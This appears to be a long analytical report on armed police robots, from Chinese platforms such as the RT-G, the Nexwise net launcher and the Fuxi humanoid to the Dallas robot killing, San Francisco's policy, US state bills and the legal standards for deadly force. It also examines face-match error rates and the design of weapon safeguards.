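*Medical risk.* A camera cannot show whether someone has a heart condition that could make a shock more dangerous. The risk of a bad fall is easier to reduce, because a patrol robot already has a map, and its owners can mark platform edges, escalators and the tops of stairs as places where the weapon will not work. Operators also need rules on using the weapon against children, pregnant women and frail people. Trained staff must be close by to check the person after a shock and give first aid.

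Repeated shocks need a limit that does not depend on the operator's restraint, because a person who has just been shocked may be unable to obey, and on video this can look like resistance. A timer in the weapon's circuit should end each shock after a fixed time, and another shock should require a new approval. After a set number of shocks, determined by medical evidence, the weapon should lock until an officer resets it at the robot. If the robot's confirmation is lost in a network fault, the control software may send the firing command again, and the person would receive two shocks when the operator approved only one. Engineers can prevent this by numbering the commands and having the robot ignore duplicates.

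If the robot loses its link to the control room, its weapon should lose power. The control room can send a brief signal several times a second, and a relay can cut the weapon's circuit when the signal has been missing for half a second, even in the middle of a shock. The robot should then release anyone it is holding and stop moving. Anyone with a radio jammer could disarm such a robot, but that risk is acceptable in most police work as long as officers are near enough to take over.

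A failing link can mislead the operator more than a dead one, because the picture may freeze while the firing command still gets through. The operator would then be acting on an outdated view of the scene. If every image carried a time stamp, the robot could reject a command based on an old one. This check and the power cut-off have to run on the robot itself. CIO Australia reported that AnBot used cloud services on the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, and any safeguard that ran there would fail when the connection did.

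## Chinese police robots since 2024

AnBot seems to have reached the market without its weapon, but other Chinese companies have since offered armed robots to the police. Logon Technology's RT-G is a rolling ball with a net gun and tear gas. Nexwise has a robot dog that fires nets. Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, has shown Fuxi, a humanoid robot with a baton and a riot shield.

Many of the robots that Chinese police are testing are unarmed. The T2, a 98-kilogram traffic robot from SUPCON Information, uses cameras and radar to spot riders without helmets and pedestrians who cross against the lights. It is part of a pilot project and has no powers of arrest, according to CP24's *China puts robocops on traffic duty minus the arrest powers* (2026). At a police equipment fair in May 2025, Wuba Intelligent Technology demonstrated a robot dog that patrols routes set by officers. According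 to People's Daily's *China International Exhibition on Police Equipment kicks off in Beijing*, the robot alerts a command centre if someone kicks it, and software there can identify the person's face and track them. An officer can then issue a warning over the intercom.

### The RT-G

The RT-G is about 60 centimetres across and weighs 125 kilograms. When a heavy pendulum inside it swings forward, the ball's centre of gravity moves ahead of the point where it touches the ground, and the ball rolls. Shifting the pendulum to one side steers it. Researchers at Zhejiang University described a machine originally meant for exploring fires, caves and even other planets, according to eWeek's *China Tests Autonomous 'Spherical' Robot Police Unit in Cities* (2026). The RT-G floats and cannot get stuck on its back, and Logon says its battery lasts up to 10 hours.

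The RT-G's weapons are a net gun, tear gas, a device that disperses people with sound, and grenades of an unspecified type. Its body may be more dangerous than any of these, because at its top speed of 35 kilometres per hour it has about 35 times the kinetic energy of a Knightscope K5 at full speed. That is as much as a cyclist and bicycle with a combined weight of 100 kilograms have at 39 kilometres per hour. eWeek describes footage in which the ball-shaped robot chases suspects and knocks them down.

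Cameras on the RT-G's sides feed face-recognition software that looks for wanted people. It is less clear what the robot does after a match. The introduction to heise online's *Fighting crime* says the robot arrests criminals "autonomously with its arsenal of weapons", and eWeek writes that it can respond autonomously or call for human backup. Neither article attributes the claim to a named developer or describes a test of it. According to heise online, a video published by the British tabloid The Sun shows how autonomous crime-fighting "is supposed to work", but this does not establish who was steering the robot. AnBot's developers said that a person fired its weapon, but there is no clear statement of that kind for the RT-G.

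The strongest evidence is about how the RT-G moves. The videos show the ball crossing mud and water, and heise online reports trial patrols in public alongside police officers. eWeek wrote in June 2026 that the robot was already patrolling city streets, but the recently viral videos dated from 2024, so the trial may have ended by then. Neither outlet reports that an RT-G has used a weapon on a member of the public. eWeek cautions that the robot does not prove autonomous enforcement is ready for everyday use.

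### The Nexwise net launcher

Mandal (2026) reports in *DSA 2026* that Nexwise demonstrated its robot dog to Malaysian officials in early 2026 and exhibited it at a defence fair in Kuala Lumpur that April. The dog weighs 15 kilograms, navigates with lidar, and plans its own path around obstacles. In August the company showed the net launcher at the World Robot Conference in Beijing.

Nexwise's net launcher uses electromagnetic force instead of gunpowder and works at 5 to 10 metres. One version can fire two nets in succession. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, reports the staff's claim that it is quieter than a gunpowder launcher and so less likely to cause panic. The company also promises safe restraint, but the article cites no injury tests. A person whose arms are caught in a net cannot break a fall. This risk matters in schools and hospitals, two of the places where Nexwise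 wants to sell the system.

The company says the dog identifies a target, a person controls the net launcher remotely, and security staff deal with whoever is caught. Zeng Yuan-yuan, a Nexwise director, similarly told Mandal that the dog detects possible threats by itself, alerts a command centre and can lock onto a target. Zeng said an operator then sends further instructions, such as playing a spoken warning. If the company keeps to this arrangement, a human is in the loop for every shot.

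As with AnBot, though, the software picks out a suspect before the operator gets involved. If the launcher stays pointed at that person while the loudspeaker broadcasts a threat to shoot, the robot is already using force under the UN's definition.

Nexwise also gives customers a programming interface for attaching other equipment, and Mandal reports that the platform can take weapon systems. A customer might use the interface to connect the detection software directly to a launcher, bypassing the operator. It is unknown whether Nexwise blocks this. The reports describe demonstrations and exhibitions but do not name a police force that uses the robot.

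### Fuxi

Norinco presented Fuxi, a full-size humanoid weighing about 90 kilograms, at the same conference in Beijing. In People's Daily's *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026), the company lists the robot's tasks as sentry duty, patrols, reconnaissance and work in hazardous areas, and does not mention riots.

The robots nonetheless appeared at the conference with police batons and shields. This detail comes from an October 2026 report by the Japanese news agency Kyodo, relayed by the Ukrainian financial news site Мінфін in *Китай випробовує гуманоїдних роботів для патрулювання та протидії масовим заворушенням*. According to this second-hand account, Fuxi can detect suspicious people, make the movements of a baton strike and push people back with a shield. The developers trained it on movement data from armed police officers and want it to patrol alongside them after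 further tests.

China's paramilitary force, the People's Armed Police, has also studied using robots against riots. Inshorts' *China's armed police consider using robots to control riots*, a very short summary, mentions machines that would pick out "key instigators" in a crowd and set up roadblocks. Picking out instigators is much harder than recognising a face, because the software would have to judge who is leading whom. Frances Eve feared this use when she warned that the authorities could turn AnBot against political groups.

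Fuxi copies its operator's movements. Norinco calls the system "external avatar" and says it had to work out how to sense human motion, transfer it to a different body and coordinate the robot's limbs. Systems of this kind generally record the angles of the operator's joints and convert them to fit the robot's proportions, since the operator's reach may differ from the robot's. A balance controller then alters any movement that would tip the robot over. The robot therefore copies the operator least exactly when someone is shoving its shield and the controller has to correct the most.

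Fuxi's training data make it harder to tell who controls a baton strike. If the robot copies an operator's arm movements, the operator determines when the baton moves, how fast and roughly where. If it has learned to strike from recordings of police officers, the operator may only choose the action, while the software works out the speed and path. A human is in the loop in both cases. Accounts of Fuxi mention remote control and training data but don't explain how the two fit together. They also don't mention any device that lets the operator feel resistance. Without one, an operator guiding the baton with their own arm movements would have little idea how hard it had landed.

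Norinco claims that the robot follows its operator without noticeable delay. But the Russian technology article *Китай показал 90-килограммового гуманоидного робота-аватара для опасных операций* (2026) points out that the company has not published a measured delay, the robot's payload or the connection quality it needs. Norinco has also not published data on how the robot behaves when the connection is poor. If the signal drops, a humanoid is harder to make safe than a wheeled robot, because cutting the power would make it fall, possibly onto someone. The robot has to keep balancing by itself while it lowers the baton.

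Some of Fuxi's functions need no operator. Norinco says the robot identifies people and raises alerts on sentry duty. The company also advertised a night-time demonstration of several robots with "closed-loop response", but does not explain whether that response would be a message to a guard or something more forceful. The public demonstrations do not show Fuxi deciding to use force, and its police role appears to be at the testing stage.

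### Humanoids for the Chinese army

Fuxi also appears in a Reuters review by Eduardo Baptista, published in September 2026, of more than 100 Chinese military procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other documents. Reuters found no evidence that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had placed an armed humanoid in an operational unit. The finding does not directly cover the People's Armed Police, a separate force, and military records open to journalists are unlikely to be complete.

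In May 2025 the PLA invited bids to supply a humanoid robot. Four months later, a notice with a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology, where AnBot originated, called for a system for humanoid perception and object handling. Reuters could not find out whether anyone had won either contract. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label camera, radar and motion data for humanoids. That is a small sum for an army, and it suggests the PLA was still gathering training data.

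In August 2025, researchers at the same university described a possible use in which six robots (humanoids, robot dogs or vehicles) would split into two teams and clear a building room by room alongside soldiers. They expected the equipment to be available in five to ten years. The Straits Times' *From dance floor to war*, which carries the Reuters article, notes that the researchers left out the weapons, the rules of engagement and the treatment of civilians. Civilians are the main legal difficulty of fighting in a building, so the paper gives little indication of whether such an assault could comply with the law of war.

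A July 2025 article in the army's newspaper discussed how a robot might be authorised to fire at a living target that a human had verified. A person who confirms that a figure is an enemy soldier has not necessarily approved the shot if the robot chooses when to fire, because the soldier may surrender in between. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI weapons should remain under human control.

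Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thought humanoid robots were not yet practical on a battlefield but could be in five to ten years. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, saw advantages to legs and hands in buildings, tunnels and ships, but expected four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots to be cheaper for simple reconnaissance and supply. The US Army is also interested in military humanoids and launched a competition for them in 2025.

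In early December 2026, Chinese state television showed a humanoid robot in a helmet and body armour at an ordnance testing ground. It crawled forward, put down a demolition charge and waved three four-legged "robot wolves" forward. The charge was a dummy, according to The Straits Times' *China unveils humanoid military robot ahead of Zhuhai air show*. The wave was probably for show, since the broadcaster said the machines coordinate through a communications device on the humanoid that links them by optical fibre, 5G and radio.

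Prototypes exist for combat engineering, reconnaissance and defence against chemical weapons. *珠海航展"未来战士"来了 降低人员伤亡新利器* (2026), a commentary republished by the Chinese news portal 中华网, adds that no version carries a rifle. This matches the other descriptions of the footage, but the commentary is weak evidence. It appeared on 4 December and describes people crowding around the robot at the Zhuhai air show, which was not due to open until 7 December.

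Wang Xiaosen, a Norinco spokesman, said that the robot's optical and radar sensors let it navigate and patrol autonomously. But the military commentator Song Zhongping judged from the video that it still needs a person to steer it around obstacles, according to Global Times' *China unveils humanoid robot soldier, showcases human-machine combat integration*. In the only demonstration that clearly showed who was in control, the robot copied the squats and arm movements of a television reporter in a motion-tracking suit. Army cadets in Nanjing had shown a simpler motion-controlled fighting robot in November 2025, according to eWeek's *China Unveils 'Real Steel' Combat Robot in High-Tech Military Showcase*.

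The December robot may be a Fuxi. UA.News' *China unveils humanoid robot for combat support* reports that Norinco developed it, and it copies its operator as Fuxi does. 中华网's *中国航展上，人形机器兵首次亮相！* (2026) reports that Chinese state television called it the operator's *shenwai huashen*, roughly a second body outside one's own. Norinco's name for the Fuxi control system, "External avatar", may well be a translation of the same phrase.

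However, none of the accounts of the December footage uses the name Fuxi, not even the detailed one by 盛, *中國人形機械兵首亮相珠海航展 能匍匐放炸藥 可與機械狼配合*. State media also presented the footage as a first public appearance, although Norinco had exhibited Fuxi in August. "First" may refer only to the military version. The two robots probably share a control system and may share a body, but nobody has publicly confirmed that they are the same model.

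China will require export licences for some legged and wheel-legged robots from 29 December 2026. The commerce ministry cites possible military use in reconnaissance and handling explosives, according to CNews' *Китай выпустил человекоподобного робота-солдата. Видео* (2026). The controls could affect buyers abroad, because Chinese firms supplied about 95 per cent of the world's humanoids in 2025. Exported police robots must also work with local police computer systems, obtain certification and comply with data-protection rules, according to an executive at the robot maker Aimoga quoted in The Star's *Guess who's policing the streets?* (2026).

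### How many face matches are wrong

A patrol robot that looks for wanted people compares each passing face with a watch list. Suppose that 20,000 people pass it in a day, that 2 of them are wanted, and that the software detects 99 per cent of wanted people and wrongly matches 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

The software wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand, but the robot then produces about 20 false alerts (0.001 × 19,998) and about 2 correct ones (0.99 × 2), so only about 1 alert in 11 is correct.

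If each alert triggered a net, the robot would catch 20 innocent people in a day along with the 2 wanted ones. Tear gas would be worse because it would also reach everyone nearby, including the officers on patrol with the robot. An operator who checks each alert can prevent most of these mistakes. But if the operator wrongly confirms one false match in ten, the robot will still net 2 innocent people, as many as it catches correctly. Ten of every 11 alerts are wrong in this example, so the operator will get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a real one.

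A correct match does not justify force either, since a wanted person may pose no immediate threat.

These error rates are illustrative and do not describe any particular robot. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, measured real error rates in the live facial recognition system used by police in London and South Wales. At the recommended setting, the software detected 89 per cent of the people on its watchlist. It wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 6,000 with a list of 10,000 faces, and about 1 in 60,000 with a list of 1,000. The rate was higher with the longer list because the software compared each passer-by with ten times as many faces.

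With the longer list, the crowd of 20,000 would produce between 3 and 4 false alerts and nearly 2 correct ones, so about 1 alert in 3 would be correct, compared with about 5 in 6 with the shorter list. If false matches kept rising in proportion to the length of the list, a list of a million faces would produce more than 300 false alerts a day at the same setting. Police could tighten the setting, but they would then miss more wanted people.

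Results on the street can be much better. London's Metropolitan Police, in its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025), counted 10 false alerts among 2,077 in a year when its cameras scanned more than 3 million faces. People on the list walked past far more often than in the illustration, about 1 in 1,500 compared with 1 in 10,000, which raises the share of correct alerts. There were also far fewer false alerts than expected from the laboratory rate, which a stricter setting may partly explain. Eight of the 10 people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure bias, but they are a reason to test for it before connecting a match to any kind of force.

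A robot would probably match faces less accurately than the London cameras. Police there can choose where to put a camera and how to angle it. The RT-G's cameras sit on a ball that reaches little higher than an adult's knee, so they film faces steeply from below while the ball is moving. The robot may also pass the same person several times, each time risking another false match. None of the reports on the RT-G gives an error rate.

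### The rules on faces and force

Chinese law lets the police use face recognition in public on broad terms. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, anyone may install cameras or identification equipment in a public place only if public security requires it, and must put up clear signs. The installer may use the images only for public security unless the people in them separately consent. In June 2025, measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security took effect. They repeat the requirements of necessity and signs, and ban the equipment from private spaces such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and public toilets.

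Both texts restrict the purpose much more than the method. Neither requires police to get a court's permission before scanning a crowd or limits the search to people suspected of serious crimes. The rule on signs suits a fixed camera better than a robot, because the area a robot records moves with it. People might be able to read a notice on the robot only after its cameras had captured their faces.

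The State Council's 1996 regulations on police equipment and weapons class batons and tear gas as police implements, separate from firearms. Officers may use these implements after a warning has failed, in listed situations such as fights, attacks on police and unlawful demonstrations, and must stop once the offence has stopped. The list does not include a face match, but because it includes unlawful demonstrations, a Fuxi with a baton could have a legal basis for confronting a peaceful protest that the authorities had not permitted.

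Nets are harder to classify. The regulations separately allow officers to use restraints such as handcuffs and ropes when they catch a suspect who might escape or become violent. If a net counts as a restraint, police could argue that they may fire one at a wanted person who is about to run. But a net fired from 10 metres away can cause injuries that handcuffs normally do not. The regulations also assume that an officer gives the warning and judges its effect. They were written long before any machine could do either, and do not specify what approval a robot would need.

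The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, has banned police from identifying people in public by live remote biometrics, including face recognition, since February 2025, except for three purposes. Police may use them to search for particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, or for missing people; to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism; and to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must allow the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

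A robot on routine patrol with a general list of wanted people would not qualify. Even during an approved search, the Act forbids decisions based solely on the system's output if they have an adverse legal effect on a person. That would presumably rule out a net that fires automatically on a match, since the net detains whoever it hits. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a soldier's robot would be exempt unless police also used it.

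## Police robots and deadly force in Dallas and San Francisco

On 7 July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with a robot built for bomb disposal. No American police force had killed anyone with a robot before, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). In 2022, the San Francisco police sought written permission to use robots for deadly force. The city's legislators granted it, then reversed the decision a week later.

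Police in both cities operate their robots by remote control, so neither case involves software that chooses targets. The dispute is about when police may kill someone from a safe position.

### The killing in Dallas

Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on officers during a protest against police brutality in central Dallas, killing four city police officers and one transit officer. Police then cornered him at El Centro College. KERA News places him in the parking garage, while FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* places him inside a college building.

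Officers negotiated with Johnson for hours. David Brown, then the police chief, said that Johnson asked how many officers he had hit and told the negotiators how many more he wanted to kill. Brown also said at the time that Johnson claimed to have planted bombs in the area.

Brown asked his team for a plan, and the command staff agreed to send in the robot with an explosive charge. The robot was about the size of a lawnmower, with cameras and a long arm. The police drove it towards Johnson and set off the charge close to him. A human was in the loop throughout, since people chose the target, steered the robot and decided when to detonate the charge.

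Brown said he chose the robot because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat to his officers, according to the Daily Herald's *Officials*. Government Technology's *San Francisco PD releases draft of robot deadly force policy* reports that police argued they had no other way to engage Johnson. Brown said in 2016 that a police sniper would have had to move into Johnson's line of fire to get a shot.

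That explains why the police did not send in officers, but it does not rule out a longer siege or tear gas. The police had few options if they aimed to end the stand-off that night. To prevent further deaths, they could also have kept Johnson cornered, provided he could not shoot anyone from where he was and had no bombs to set off. Outsiders cannot properly check either condition because the authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations.

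In Dallas County a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, must examine every police shooting, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. In January 2018 the grand jury declined to charge the officers. Such decisions come without published reasons and set no precedent, so this one does not establish that the explosive was a last resort. The prosecutor returned the evidence to the police. Brown had already told reporters that the choice was no "ethical dilemma" for him and that he would make it again.

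### San Francisco's draft policy

In September 2021 California passed AB 481, a law governing police use of what it calls military equipment. This includes armoured vehicles, tear gas and any remotely piloted ground vehicle, even an unarmed one. Police need their local elected body to approve a policy for using this equipment. They must then report every year on how they used it, what it cost, and any complaints or violations, and hold a public meeting. The elected body can refuse to renew the policy.

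In San Francisco that body is the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature. The police had 17 robots, 12 of them working. A spokesperson told Mission Local (2022) that officers had never used one to attack anybody. Officers used the robots to inspect suspected bombs and to look into places that were dangerous or hard to reach.

The first draft of the policy did not mention deadly force by robots. Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee reviewing it, added a sentence: "Robots shall not be used as a Use of Force against any person." The police replaced it with permission to kill if lives were in imminent danger and the danger outweighed any other available force option. That wording is hard to parse, since a danger cannot outweigh an option. Peskin said he accepted the police's version because they had persuaded him that deadly force might sometimes be the only option.

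On 29 November 2022 the board approved a revised version by 8 votes to 3. It set three conditions. Someone's life had to be in imminent danger. Officers had to have tried other force or de-escalation without success, or to have evaluated these alternatives and concluded that they would not work. And the chief, the assistant chief or one particular deputy chief had to authorise the robot's use.

The digital rights group EFF pointed to the "or" in the second condition, which let officers consider the alternatives without trying any of them. Supervisor Hillary Ronen proposed requiring officers to try them first, but the board rejected her amendment. The "or" is reasonable for an officer, who may face a raised gun and have no time to try anything else. It is harder to defend for a robot, because an emergency that leaves time to find a senior official to approve its use, then fetch, equip and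 drive it to the scene, will often leave time to try an alternative.

The police presented the policy as a precaution. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), Chief William Scott called robots a "last resort option" against mass violence. The department said it had no armed robots and no plans to fit any with guns. In extreme cases, a robot might carry an explosive charge to break into a building where a violent person was hiding, or to incapacitate or disorient that person.

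The department classed this kind of charge as an intermediate use of force, or as a higher level if it caused serious injury or death. Classifying force partly by its result is a poor way to control it, because officers need to know before the explosion which rules apply. However, the same statement required a senior official's approval because the charge was potentially deadly.

Opponents also disputed the police's examples. The police said that such a robot would have been useful in the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, in which a gunman fired from a hotel room. Supervisor Dean Preston replied that detonating a bomb inside a hotel was probably a bad idea. The police also suggested using a robot against a suicide bomber, but EFF objected that the robot's charge could set off the bomber's own device. Both objections are good arguments against explosives, but not against every robot weapon.

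### The ban and its limits

On 6 December the board reversed its decision and banned robots from using deadly force. It had faced a week of protest and warnings about militarised policing, according to Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots patrol* (2022). Supervisor Gordon Mar said he had become "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports.

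Fortune describes the vote as unanimous. The *City Hall Digest* from TogetherSF Action, an advocacy group that thought the board was wasting its time, lists dissenters, including Supervisor Catherine Stefani. Both accounts could be correct if the dissenters opposed adding the ban but then voted for the whole policy. The group also called the ban temporary because the supervisors planned to revisit the subject in committee.

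The ban nonetheless remains. The policy took effect in January 2023, and the San Francisco Police Department's current *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy* states, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." On 30 June 2026 the supervisors voted 11–0 to let the police continue using the equipment as described in the latest annual report, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026).

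The current rule bars robots only from using deadly force, whereas the sentence Peskin first proposed would have barred them from using any force against a person, including tear gas or an electric shock. The rule allows police to use robots for arrests, search warrants and other listed purposes, and its section on robots does not separately ban less-lethal weapons. Under the department's old classification, an officer might also claim that a charge intended to disorient someone was intermediate rather than deadly force, but this defence would be weak because the department itself had called such a charge potentially lethal.

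In practice, San Francisco police have used their robots for scouting. In 2025 they deployed small throwable robots seven times to find suspects in high-risk operations and searches, with no injuries, according to the department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They used their other robots only in training.

AB 481 does not ban armed robots, so other Californian cities can make a different choice. Oakland's police dropped a proposal for lethal robots in October 2022 but hoped to return to it later. Jennifer Tu of the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation that follows these policies, told Mission Local she understood that most departments' policies did not mention robots. If so, the only local limits in those places would be general restrictions on force.

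### State bills up to 2026

State legislators have mostly worried about privately owned armed robots. Manufacturers' terms of sale can prohibit buyers from adding weapons, but a criminal law would also apply to people who never agreed to those terms. Robot manufacturers have supported such laws, partly because home-made armed robots attract millions of views online and damage the industry's reputation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Killer Robots Targeted in Statehouses From Boston to Sacramento* (2024). Legislators have found it difficult to decide whether to exempt the police.

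In 2024, California's legislature passed a ban, AB 2681, without a dissenting vote. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) reports that the bill deliberately had no exception for law enforcement, but an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, apparently of the same bill, lists an exception for officials who dispose of explosives. The police would therefore have kept their bomb robots but lost the option of arming them against people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September because he thought it restricted police too much.

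A successor bill, SB 93, passed a Senate committee in April 2025 after a tense debate over a police exemption, according to Daily Journal's *'Killer robots' bill debate turns tense over exception for police* (2025). The legislative record for California Legislature's *Weapons* (2025) shows that the bill failed in February 2026.

A Massachusetts bill got further than SB 93, passing the state's House of Representatives by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026. During the debate, one supporter cited a man in Tennessee who had planned to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, according to Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026). The bill then went to a Senate committee, and LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it there at the end of August, a month after the formal session ended.

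The Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) would make it a crime to build, sell, own or operate an armed robot, with up to five years in prison for a first offence. Police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related testing and training. They would need a warrant to use a robot wherever a human officer would need one, and would have to file quarterly reports of every use.

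Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that police could use robots in "emergency situations involving imminent threats". The Massachusetts bill itself is stricter, because its emergency exception covers property and no exception mentions force against a person. A killing like the one in Dallas would probably be illegal under the bill. But San Francisco police had discussed blowing open a building with a violent person inside, and a Massachusetts department could describe that as destroying property, even if the blast killed someone.

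The bill also bans anyone, including officials, from physically restraining a person with a robot, so police would struggle to justify a net-firing machine like Nexwise's. The training exception, which is the third permitted use, seems to contain a drafting error. It covers training for the second use and for training itself, but not for bomb disposal.

New York lawmakers have proposed bills that treat the police in opposite ways. The Responsible Robotics Act would ban armed robots for civilians but exempt the police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S3049* (2025) would bar police from using robots that are armed or might injure someone, and from using robots for surveillance. That bill was still in committee in January 2026, according to LegiList's *S 3049* (2025).

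### What police must show before they kill

The main international rules for a police robot come from human rights law, since the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons concern the law of war. In Havana in 1990, a United Nations congress adopted the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials. They are not a treaty, but human rights courts and UN bodies use them to interpret the right to life.

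Principle 9 allows officers to use firearms against people in self-defence, or in defence of others, against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They may also use them to prevent a particularly serious crime that gravely threatens life, or to arrest or stop the escape of someone who presents such a danger. In every case, officers may use firearms only when less extreme means are insufficient. Intentional killing is lawful only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The text refers to firearms, but it would make little sense to allow police more freedom with explosives.

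Principle 2 is less well known but more relevant to robots. Under it, governments should equip officers with shields, helmets and bulletproof vests so they have less need for weapons. By this reasoning, a remotely controlled robot that keeps an officer out of danger should reduce the use of force.

The UN's guidance on less-lethal weapons adds that officers should delay contact with a person if the delay makes violence less likely and endangers nobody. A department that sends in a robot should therefore have to explain why it could not wait.

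The test under the US Constitution is more permissive. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989) the Supreme Court held that police force must be objectively reasonable. Courts consider the seriousness of the crime, whether the suspect poses an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect is resisting or fleeing. They judge the facts from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for split-second decisions. *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) had already ruled out shooting a fleeing suspect unless officers had probable cause to believe the suspect posed a serious danger.

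Reasonableness does not generally require officers to choose the least harmful option. In *Plakas v. Drinski* (1994), a federal appeals court rejected the argument that police must try every feasible alternative before using deadly force that is otherwise justified. The Dallas police had a strong case under this test because Johnson had killed five officers, was still armed and said he wanted to kill more. Their case under the Basic Principles is less certain because it depends on whether anyone could have contained him without further deaths.

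Some American law is moving closer to the international standard. Since 2020, California has allowed deadly force only when an officer reasonably believes it is necessary to defend human life. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that judges must consider all the circumstances of a shooting, including earlier events, not just the moment of danger. A court reviewing a robot killing would therefore have to consider the hours before the explosion as well as the final seconds.

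The *Graham* test is also awkward to apply to remote control, because the operator sees the scene through cameras and is not there in the ordinary sense. Courts give officers some latitude because they must decide quickly under threat, and an operator in another room has a much weaker claim to that latitude.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016, similarly argued in *Human Rights and the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems (AWS) During Domestic Law Enforcement* (2016) that if technology gives people more control over force, they should meet a higher standard of responsibility for it. He opposed any police use of weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Police have a duty to protect the public, and Heyns thought judging whether force was justified required more personal involvement in policing than in war.

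Human Rights Watch's 2025 report assesses machines that select their own targets against the requirements that police force be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Those requirements also apply to the Dallas robot, although the report's objections about software misreading people do not directly apply to it.

### A robot has no life to defend

Police officers often justify a shooting by saying that they feared for their own lives. That justification does not apply to a robot, and it usually does not apply to an operator behind a wall. One might conclude that robots should never use deadly force.

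That conclusion goes too far, because the law also allows police to kill in defence of others. If a gunman is shooting hostages, it makes no difference to the hostages whether an officer or a robot stops him. In Dallas, Brown said that he was protecting his officers, who were within reach of an armed man.

The argument does rule out using deadly force to protect the machine. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023) make this point in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* while considering when a person may use force against a robot. American self-defence law generally requires a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm and a proportionate response. A robot is property with no right to preserve itself, so people may sometimes destroy one in response to a threat that would not justify killing a human attacker.

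Zhu and colleagues add that courts may need to define reasonable fear generously, because most people don't know how robots behave. Someone who hits an approaching police robot may be frightened rather than aggressive. The researchers were writing about ordinary robots in public places, and a court would probably be less lenient towards a suspect who resisted a lawful arrest. An unlawful attack on a robot is still only damage to property unless it endangers a person.

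Arming the robot complicates this, because a suspect who overpowers it may be able to take its gun. That would endanger officers and bystanders, and the police could claim to be defending them by using force to keep the robot. An unarmed robot avoids that problem.

The argument is strongest on patience. Suppose a man raises an object, and the officer facing him has a 40 per cent chance of being shot dead if the officer waits. If the officer shoots first, there is a 60 per cent chance of killing a man who was not about to fire. People disagree about what the officer should do, and the law tolerates some mistakes because the officer's life is at stake.

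If the officer sends a robot instead and nobody else is in range, waiting has a 40 per cent chance of getting the robot damaged, while shooting first still has a 60 per cent chance of killing someone needlessly. Even San Francisco's most expensive robot, which cost about $268,000, would be a small loss compared with a life. So the operator should wait until the object is clearly a gun, and can usually keep waiting even after the man has fired at the robot.

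If a hostage is standing where the officer would have been, waiting again carries a 40 per cent chance that an innocent person will die. The same is true if wounded people are bleeding nearby or the suspect can set off a bomb. The robot lets police wait only when the operator and everybody else are out of danger.

In Dallas, the case for waiting depends on whether the officers had to stay in Johnson's line of fire. If they could have moved behind solid cover and still kept him contained, they could have used the robot to watch him and keep talking to him without risking anyone. But if he had bombs he could set off, or could have shot his way out, more people might have died in a longer siege. Brown had to decide without knowing which was true. The case for waiting would be stronger if the withheld evidence showed that Johnson had stopped firing.

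An explosive is also a poor weapon for a patient operator, because it offers no step between threatening someone and probably killing them. Police can use a robot with a loudspeaker, a phone line and a camera to talk to a suspect, who can then surrender to the machine without walking towards armed officers. An unarmed robot therefore allows most of the restraint that a robot makes possible.

### Does distance make force easier?

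Critics reply that police departments will not use robots this patiently. Tu told Mission Local that hurting someone through a video screen is very different from hurting a person in front of you. An officer who faces a suspect in person may hesitate and notice that the suspect is confused, injured or trying to give up. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), also quoted there, warns that a robot's limited view of a scene makes inappropriate force and wrong targets more likely. The UN guidance raises the same concern about weapons that work from afar.

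Armed robots also change a commander's incentives. Officers can die storming a room, so commanders have a strong reason to keep negotiating. A robot removes much of that risk, and a commander who would have negotiated until morning might now end the stand-off at midnight. EFF fears that police would gradually extend the use of armed robots from extreme emergencies to more ordinary operations, as it says they have done with other equipment.

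Distance can also slow a decision down. A frightened officer may fire at a sudden movement, whereas an operator can watch the recording again or ask a colleague what is on the screen. Several people can share responsibility for the decision, although each may then feel less responsible.

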